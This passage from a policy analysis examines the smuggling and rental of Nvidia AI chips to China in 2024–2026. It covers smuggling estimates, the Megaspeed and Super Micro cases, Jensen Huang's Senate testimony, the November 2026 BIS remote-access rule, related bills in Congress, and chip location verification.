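| Moonshot AI, China | Not public | No known charges; Moonshot disputes the filings |
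| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips | Criminal investigation; no public charges |

The Super Micro case is by far the largest to reach court. The Washington Examiner notes that one of the three defendants co-founded the company and sat on its board. OBON, the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the charge independently of what inspectors saw in a warehouse. Prosecutors say that most of what OBON ordered ended up in China, though they have given a figure only for the servers that went there in spring 2025.

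Aperia is awkward for Nvidia because, like Megaspeed, it was an official Nvidia cloud partner, and one of the first in Southeast Asia. Grunewald notes that the buyer in such cases is usually an obscure firm with no evident need for so many chips, and that it still manages to get them.

The amounts in the charges can be much larger than what reached China. In the Hao Global case, a man named Hsu agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, according to the plea agreement described by The Wire China. Only about 1,776, roughly a quarter of the order, are believed to have arrived. Lenovo says the buyer falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part. The $170 million in the March 2026 plot is likewise the value of what the defendants allegedly planned to send.

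Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, appears to have rented smuggled chips inside China. According to Chinese financing filings, it rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, they show that chips can be resold and rented out by companies that Nvidia would have no obvious reason to watch.

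In the biggest claim about any individual, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The figures are consistent with each other, since they imply about $31,000 per chip, close to the $34,000 average for Megaspeed's imports. But the claim rests on two unnamed people, and no public shipping record supports the total. It is also unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought, so adding the 240,000 to Megaspeed's missing 50,000 could count some of them twice.

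Bloomberg has also reported signs that a group of linked Chinese companies smuggled Nvidia chips, and that Alice Huang was central to the group, according to Moon's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (2026). This makes the general story more believable, but not the particular number.

### Estimates for the whole country

Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. His figure includes rentals, which were mostly legal, so it measures all the computing power China gets that the controls were meant to deny it, not just what was smuggled. The estimate depends on how many chips were smuggled into China, how many were rented abroad by Chinese companies, and how many China bought legally or made itself. Researchers have put the most work into estimating the number smuggled.

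In an earlier study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China and multiplied it by how many chips each one sold. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. Between 38 and 150 dealers were probably active in 2024. The number of chips each dealer sold was much less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 a year. The resulting estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

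Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a version of this method and adds a second, based on every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. It converts those chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do as much arithmetic, and gets a total of about 282,000. It then lowers the total to account for allegations that might be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting central estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 700,000 from counting dealers. Combining the two methods gives the central estimate of 660,000 that Croucher cites and the wide 90% range around it.

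The estimate depends most on the assumed share of smuggling that goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, so it multiplies the known cases by four. The multiplier would be 1.25 if 80% were detected and ten if 10% were. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

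Almost nine-tenths of the list's total also comes from two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000). The Super Micro case has not gone to trial, and prosecutors have not charged anyone in the Megaspeed case. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. If Nvidia really has found them all, the list's total would fall by about two-fifths, but the estimate based on dealers would not change.

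| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates are fairly close but not independent. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure and projected it forward, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same study. An error in the assumed volume per dealer would affect all three estimates.

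*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Megaspeed's average price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips. Not every server holds AI chips, and two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Still, a more than sixfold mismatch in this product on this route is hard to explain by differences in record-keeping alone.

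The total that researchers can document shipment by shipment is tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records it had. A careful smuggler would keep the chips' names out of such records.

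Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough test of Grunewald's "almost half". They imply that by the end of 2025 China had bought legally or made for itself the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. For smuggled and rented chips to make up exactly half of the total, they would have to match that 1.2 million:

- With 660,000 smuggled, Chinese companies would need to rent about 540,000 H100-equivalents abroad.
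- With 290,000 smuggled, they would need to rent about 910,000.
- With 1.6 million smuggled, the share would be above half without any rentals.

The 86,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia located included many Blackwells, so they may have been equivalent to over 100,000 H100s in computing power. The middle case would therefore require four or five rental businesses of Megaspeed's size. That is a lot, since Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, but Chinese companies can also rent from many smaller firms and in other regions. On these numbers, "almost half" is plausible, but so is a third or well over half. In 2025 Grunewald estimated that smuggled chips alone made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training models in 2024, according to The Economist.

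The share also depends on how computing power is measured. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they undervalue the H20, whose strength is its memory. The almost $18 billion worth of H20s that China legally bought before the April 2025 ban count as only about 220,000 H100s. Legal chips probably make up more of China's capacity for running models, as opposed to training them, than these estimates imply.

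Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have legally entered mainland China since Trump allowed them in December 2025, less than a third of what Megaspeed imported. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland. If Beijing let them all in, a smuggled and rented share of 50% would fall to about 40%, even with no drop in smuggling.

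### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia is better placed than any outside researcher to narrow these ranges, and senators tried to make Huang do so on 3 December. Mollman and Feldman report that he conceded to the committee's chair, Tim Scott, that smuggling was happening. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, the year he publicly said there was no evidence of it. Both statements could be true if he learned of it later that year, but in that case he left a false impression uncorrected for some time.

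In his written statement, Huang was more guarded about Nvidia's own role. He said he believed the company had never sold such chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would do so. He also wrote that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that recent reports had raised further questions that Nvidia was investigating.

Those are statements about belief, but American export rules also treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Investigators can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids learning the facts. Nvidia could therefore be in trouble even if Huang believed what he wrote. The change of ownership, the tiny cash balance and the boxed equipment would all be relevant, depending on what people at Nvidia knew about them at the time.

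Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire calls his answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang also said he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold chips to. This argument has some merit, since Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and does not control every later sale. But Nvidia has some influence over those sales, because it chooses which server makers to supply and can require them to report their buyers.

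Some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors. The committee did authorise a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents. Those should include the count of Megaspeed's chips, if Nvidia counted them all.

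## Licences, limits on renting chips and the bills in Congress

Until 19 November 2026, a Singaporean company could buy thousands of Nvidia's best chips without an American licence and rent them all to a customer in China. The rule BIS issued on 16 November requires licences for both the purchase and the rental. Bills in Congress would go further on remote access, direct sales to China and chipmaking machines.

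### The limit on renting

For years the US government did not count renting out chips as exporting them. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's rule of 16 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works around this by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

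"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that BIS already uses for single chips, added up over all the chips involved. An H200 scores 15,832, so up to 757 of them stay under the limit. For the newer B200, the limit is about 333 chips.

That is still a useful amount of computing power. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 chip time. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H200, so a Chinese company renting 757 H200s could repeat that training in about five months. But it would struggle to train a model that needs ten or a hundred times as much computing.

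Splitting the chips between two buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the limit applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would suit running a finished model for many users, because each group of chips can process requests separately. It would be much less useful for training one large model, which needs the chips to exchange data constantly.

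The rule also covers operators that change customers later. If an operator buys chips for Singaporean clients and then starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese client, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. This grace period covers only existing services, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the 90 days as a delay before the whole rule takes effect. Operators that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips more than one that already has all the chips it needs.

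The government may have chosen this threat because its power over chips already installed abroad can be disputed. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had said that bona fide data-centre operators acting within the rules did not have to stop.

Recommendation systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. The Chinese customer must use the computing power only for this purpose, and the exemption comes with reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The same chips can train a language model, so enforcing this condition depends on checking what customers run.

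Under the rule, BIS will review applications for large rentals case by case, the policy it adopted for H200 sales to China in January. Officials could refuse nearly every application or approve many without changing the rule. McGuire and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, both make the rule sound stricter than it is. McGuire describes it as prohibiting China from renting large quantities of chips that it could not buy, and Moolenaar welcomed it with the words "simply not for sale" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

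It therefore matters who decides on applications. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Stuttaford cites reports that the Commerce Department had favoured a more lenient approach. BIS is part of Commerce, so that department will now process the applications, although other departments can object to its decisions.

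The threshold addresses much of Castro's objection about the burden on ordinary cloud services, since a Chinese bank that rents a few dozen chips is far below it. But an operator can't tell whether it is near the limit until it knows which customers have Chinese parent companies, so it has to investigate many customers who will never need a licence. Garekar expects every data centre in Singapore to have to audit its clients' direct and indirect owners.

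### Licences for five countries

The rule's other main requirement is a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company or belongs to one. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

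This requirement targets smuggling as well as renting. Several of the biggest known cases involved these countries. Prosecutors say that Super Micro servers went through Bangkok, and Aperia and Megaspeed were both Singapore companies. Under the old rules, the seller decided whether such a customer was genuine. Now, before any chips ship, BIS can ask who owns the customer and why it needs so many. A company with no customers and little cash, like Megaspeed in 2023, would probably struggle to answer those questions.

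A smuggler can still lie in the application or set up a company in a country that is not on the list. If BIS added countries as smugglers moved, it would always be reacting to them. The government hopes for some help from the countries themselves. It says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules.

Companies with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need a licence to send chips to their own operations in the five countries. According to Stan, they have to file monthly reports instead. Garekar points out that in Singapore this exempts Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while local operators have to apply for licences. The exemption covers only the licence for the destination, so an American cloud company that wants to rent 5,000 H200s in Singapore to a Chinese customer still needs a licence for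 that use.

Southeast Asian companies will therefore bear more of the costs that worried Castro than American cloud providers will. Nvidia could still lose sales if local operators can't get licences, though American companies might buy some of those chips instead to serve the region.

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how to keep "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. It also said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, without saying what they would be.

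The Trump administration had rejected a much broader version of this idea. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. Industry and American allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The new rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but keeps the principle that some friendly countries need licences too, applying it only to a short list.

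### Orders from chip factories

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent American chips might design its own and have them made abroad. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make chips to other companies' designs, and a company they can't lawfully supply can place its order through a front company. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip matching one made for Sophgo turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which is on the US blacklist.

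BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Biden administration's response, required factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. In April, BIS (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption, which relied on an approved designer, an approved packaging company (the firm that turns a bare chip into a finished component) or a designer that met the criteria for "authorised" status.

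The November rule removes some of these options for designers based in countries that need a licence for AI chips, or whose parent companies are based there. These countries now include Singapore and Malaysia, so a Chinese company gains less from registering a design firm in either. McGuire considers this one of the rule's improvements, and sees it as restoring Biden-era restrictions that officials had not been fully enforcing. If enforcement was the problem, though, tighter wording won't help unless BIS checks what the factories are doing.

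### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would extend export controls to the use of restricted American technology through cloud services. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had not yet become law when Castro criticised it on 12 November.

The new rule does part of what the bill's supporters wanted, but on a weaker legal basis. BIS had to tie its limit to the movement of chips because it had said in its own opinions that access over the internet was not an export. The bill would let the government regulate that access directly. This would matter most for chips already installed that will not move again, because operators have the best chance of challenging the November rule over those chips. A later administration would also find a law harder to undo, since BIS could not withdraw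 it as it can a rule.

Castro's objection about cost is stronger against a general power over remote access than against the rule, which has a threshold and an exemption. The general power could reach many more services. The cost to cloud companies would depend on the regulations Commerce wrote under the law. Congress could limit the uncertainty by putting a minimum size into the law, so that companies renting small amounts of computing power would know it didn't apply to them.

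### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875) concerns direct sales to China. Brian Mast, one of the Republican chairs who later questioned Jensen Huang, introduced the bill, and his Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. According to McGuire, the bill would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

This would change little at first, because BIS already refuses almost all such sales under its presumption of denial. But the president could no longer relax the policy alone, as Trump did with the H20 in August 2025 and the H200 that December. McGuire supports the bill as protection against "future backsliding".

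The bill would also require the government to notify Congress before it allowed certain other advanced chips to go to China and similar countries. Congress could then block the sale if both chambers passed a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. Congress has had a similar power over foreign arms sales for decades and has never stopped one this way. In 2019, for example, Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

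Castro is partly right that a congressional veto would make sales unpredictable. A buyer might well hesitate to order chips that Congress could block, and waiting for Congress would delay deliveries even if it never blocked any. But the present system isn't predictable either, as the reversals over the H20 in 2025 showed. Nvidia would at least know the rules on Blackwell for 18 months, though it would be less certain about the weaker chips it is now allowed to sell.

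Experience with arms sales suggests that the notice would matter more than the vote. Lawmakers would learn about a planned sale early enough to hold hearings and pressure the administration. They now often find out about approvals from the press or from Nvidia.

### The Match Act

The Match Act would restrict the tools that China needs to make its own chips. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines made by ASML, a Dutch company. These machines print circuit patterns on silicon with deep ultraviolet light, focused through a thin layer of water to get finer detail. China can't buy ASML's more advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so the immersion machines are the best it can get.

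The bill would not address smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. Its supporters want it because the other measures work less well if Chinese factories can make good substitutes. People disagree about whether controls slow those factories down or push them to improve faster.

Because ASML is Dutch, the US government would have to either persuade the Dutch government to stop the exports or claim authority over the machines because they contain American technology, as it does with chips made in Taiwan. Either approach would require an ally to give up sales for the sake of American policy. ASML would bear much of the cost, so Castro's concern about American companies applies mainly to American toolmakers whose products the bill also restricts.

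### Prospects before the new Congress

On 5 December, McGuire said Congress would probably pass three measures to strengthen export controls by the end of the year. They include the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, both of which Josh Hodges backed in June. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

One way to save time is to attach a bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argues against using the defence bill in ways that would harm the AI chip industry. He made this case on 17 November, when the political mood had turned sharply against Nvidia. Debating the bill separately would give lawmakers more time to examine the details, but with so few weeks left,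 Congress might then pass no law at all.

### A Singapore firm with 10,000 chips

Suppose a Singaporean-owned company wants to buy 10,000 H200s, install them in Singapore and rent them to a Chinese AI company that is not on any blacklist.

On 1 November it could have done so without a licence. The seller had to satisfy itself that the firm was not secretly Chinese and that the chips would stay in Singapore. After that, the Chinese company could use all 10,000 chips over the internet for anything the rules did not prohibit, as they did weapons work.

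The deal now needs a licence for two reasons. The chips are going to Singapore, and their combined score is 10,000 × 15,832 = 158 million, about 13 times the limit for renting to Chinese companies. If the firm rented the Chinese company no more than 757 chips and found other customers for the remaining 9,243, it would need a licence only to bring the chips into Singapore. If it built in Japan instead, which is not on the list of five, it would need a licence only because it plans to rent all 10,000 to the Chinese company.

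| Plan | 1 November 2026 | Early December 2026 | If all three bills became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install 10,000 H200s in Singapore for non-Chinese customers | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Install them in Japan and rent all 10,000 to the Chinese company | No licence | Licence needed; case-by-case review | Licence needed; Commerce could also regulate the rental itself |
| Install them in Japan and rent it 757 | No licence | No licence | Depends on the rules Commerce wrote |
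| Sell the Chinese company Blackwell chips for use in China | Licence needed; presumption of denial | Licence needed; presumption of denial | Barred for at least 18 months |

The bills would change less for this firm than the November rule has. The AI Overwatch Act covers sales to China and similar countries, so it would probably not affect a genuine Singaporean buyer. The Match Act would not apply to the firm, but if it made Chinese chips scarcer, the Chinese company might want to rent more chips abroad.

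If BIS approves the rental on condition that the firm reports who uses the chips and for what, the Chinese company still gets its computing power and the US government learns more about how it is used. If BIS refuses the application, the firm may build a smaller data centre or none.

### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

As McGuire and Castro describe them, neither the rule nor the bills would stop a Chinese-owned company from buying AI chips inside the United States. McGuire calls this a loophole and cites Aivres, the American affiliate of China's Inspur, which may have kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped.

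The gap exists because export controls apply to goods that leave the country. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, but only for "destinations outside the United States" (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). An American supplier that delivers chips to Aivres in California is not exporting them, and Aivres can then build them into servers and sell them.

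Until November, it could also ship those servers to a Singaporean customer without a licence, provided the customer was not Chinese. McGuire is criticising the rules, and his argument does not depend on Aivres having broken them.

The November rule blocks part of this route. Aivres now needs a licence to send servers with advanced chips to a Singaporean or Malaysian buyer. It also can't use the exemption for American companies to supply its own data centre in either country, because the older requirement still covers any company with a Chinese parent. But it can still buy the chips in America. It can also ship them to a non-Chinese buyer in a country where no licence is required, unless it knows the buyer will rent too many to Chinese companies or send them to China.

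A Chinese-owned company may also be able to use chips in the United States for its parent's benefit, because the new limit on renting applies to exports and transfers abroad. The rule describes its target as "overseas data centers". It would be odd for Washington to restrict a Chinese company's access to 1,000 chips in Malaysia while leaving it free to use 1,000 in Texas. American investigators can inspect a data centre in Texas and take its owner to court, which is some reason to treat the two differently, but those powers help only if investigators know who is using the data centre.

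The Remote Access Security Act might cover this kind of use, depending on its final wording. Purchases are harder to control. Requiring a licence for sales inside the United States would stretch export law well beyond its usual purpose, and might need a new law. It would also affect Chinese-owned companies that buy chips for ordinary American operations. A narrower measure would make Chinese-owned server companies report every resale of advanced chips, so the government could see when large numbers were going to a customer like Megaspeed.

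McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centres, regardless of whether Nvidia knew of any diversion. Lawmakers are choosing between remedies without that information. The gap inside the United States matters a great deal if most of Megaspeed's chips came through Aivres, but the new licence for Southeast Asia would do more if most came from other server makers.

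He also thinks the hearings showed that it is dangerous to leave private companies to enforce export controls. The November rule improves on this by giving officials a say before chips go to the five countries. Elsewhere it gives companies more to check, because chip sellers, data centres and foreign factories must all look for hidden Chinese owners. A data centre that finds one may lose its largest customer.

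## Tracking chips and inspecting buyers

A licence sets out where chips may go and who may use them, but someone has to check what happens after delivery. For this, BIS relies mostly on paperwork, a few inspectors and the sellers. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass before the end of 2026, would add checks on the chips.

### How enforcement works now

An exporter files an electronic declaration with the US government listing the goods, their value, the recipient and the destination. Officials compare these records with blacklists and earlier shipments to find suspicious exports. But the declaration covers only goods leaving the United States, so nobody has to file one when a factory in Taiwan sends servers straight to Malaysia, or when someone later ships them from Malaysia to China.

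BIS can also carry out end-use checks at buyers' sites, usually with the host government's cooperation. Since October 2022, if a government stalls and BIS can't complete a check within 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list of companies it has been unable to verify. After another 60 days, it can put the buyer on the Entity List.

BIS has few people to do this. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and there were about a dozen worldwide. BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023 for all controlled products. If those dozen officers had done all of them, each would have made two or three visits a week. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before, so it may have hired more people since. That budget also pays for licensing, and it is about a twentieth of what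 Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware.

Sellers do some of the checking. NVIDIA says it will keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to make sure its products are still where they are allowed to be. Prosecution comes last and takes time. Prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026, about a year after the servers at the centre of the case went to China.

### The Chip Security Act

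Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, S. 1705, according to FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group that supports the bill.

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) gave the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covered. The bill would also make chipmakers report possible diversion to restricted users and have the Commerce Department study further ways to prevent it, according to the Washington Examiner's endorsement of the bill.

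Lawmakers soon made the main requirement more flexible. A draft from July 2025, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several ways to comply:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular certifications by an American company that it can account for all the chips, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- signals between the chip and a trusted server that show roughly where the chip is;
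- other methods that the commerce secretary approves.

This makes the bill easier to comply with but its effect harder to predict. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could simply certify that it still has its chips. A little-known local buyer might be able to choose audits, which the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were built to defeat. The bill's effect would depend largely on which options Commerce allowed for which buyers.

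The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us). In June, Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. That text (House Rules Committee, 2026) opened with an assessment of possible security mechanisms, incentives for the industry to adopt them and a report to Congress, which suggests a slower start than the original 180 days. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) cited several sources saying that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act.

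By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a joint text. Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed for the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Scott had not previously signalled support for these bills, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

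The Chip Security Act is heading for a vote alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Faisal says the current version directs Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". Because the bill says "or inventory monitoring", Commerce might require less than that. If the final text keeps the 180-day deadline and becomes law at the end of December, Commerce would have until about the end of June 2027.

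### Locating a chip by signal delay

A trusted server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This method does not need GPS, which works badly inside a data centre.

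If a buyer has declared that a chip is in Singapore, a server there can test the claim by timing the chip's reply. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and more than 17 even at the speed of light in empty space. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in Guangzhou. The limit must be shorter for servers closer to China. The southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only about 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a server in Bangkok would need a reply within 8 milliseconds to rule out China.

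A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. Cables rarely run straight and busy networks add delay, so a chip in the same city as the server may sometimes take 30 milliseconds to answer. The checker can send many messages and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. If every reply is slow, someone should investigate.

The server must also verify which chip is responding. Modern AI chips can prove their identity by signing a message with a secret key stored in the chip. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. This would defeat the trick in the Super Micro case, because moving a serial-number sticker to a dummy server with a hair dryer doesn't give the dummy the key inside a real chip. Repeated checks would also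 help with the scheme that The Information's sources described at DeepSeek, because the checks would continue after the inspectors had left.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre from another nearby. The method also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location. The system therefore works best against smugglers without such resources, and other checks would still matter for the largest buyers.

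A chip that is switched off can't respond to a location check, and new chips may still be in their boxes, so a missing response isn't evidence of smuggling. But a rule could require the buyer to connect each chip within a set time after delivery or show an inspector where it is. BIS would then know which few sites to visit first.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's public slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone shut down a chip remotely. The fear is reasonable, because criminals or a hostile government might learn to use either one. But it is a weak objection to this bill. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, by a lobbying group that supports it, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or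 geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.)

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which data-centre operators can use to monitor their chips. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia at first presented the software mainly as a way for customers to monitor their equipment and said location verification would be optional, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

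The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review on the day Huang resigned that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

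Foster is promoting the bill, so he has an interest in claiming that Nvidia could carry out the bill's requirements, but Nvidia's own product makes the claim easy to believe. He did not say that Nvidia already knew where all its chips were, though some headlines suggest he did. The industry's doubts may also concern the harder task of tracking chips when their owner is trying to cheat. Software that helps honest customers find their own chips does not have to do that.

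Nvidia moved towards compulsory tracking as the affair grew. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Megaspeed and Aperia both had that status, so the condition covers companies like them. But a buyer willing to go without it could still get chips from a server maker.

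On 30 November, the day before Huang's interview with House members, Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

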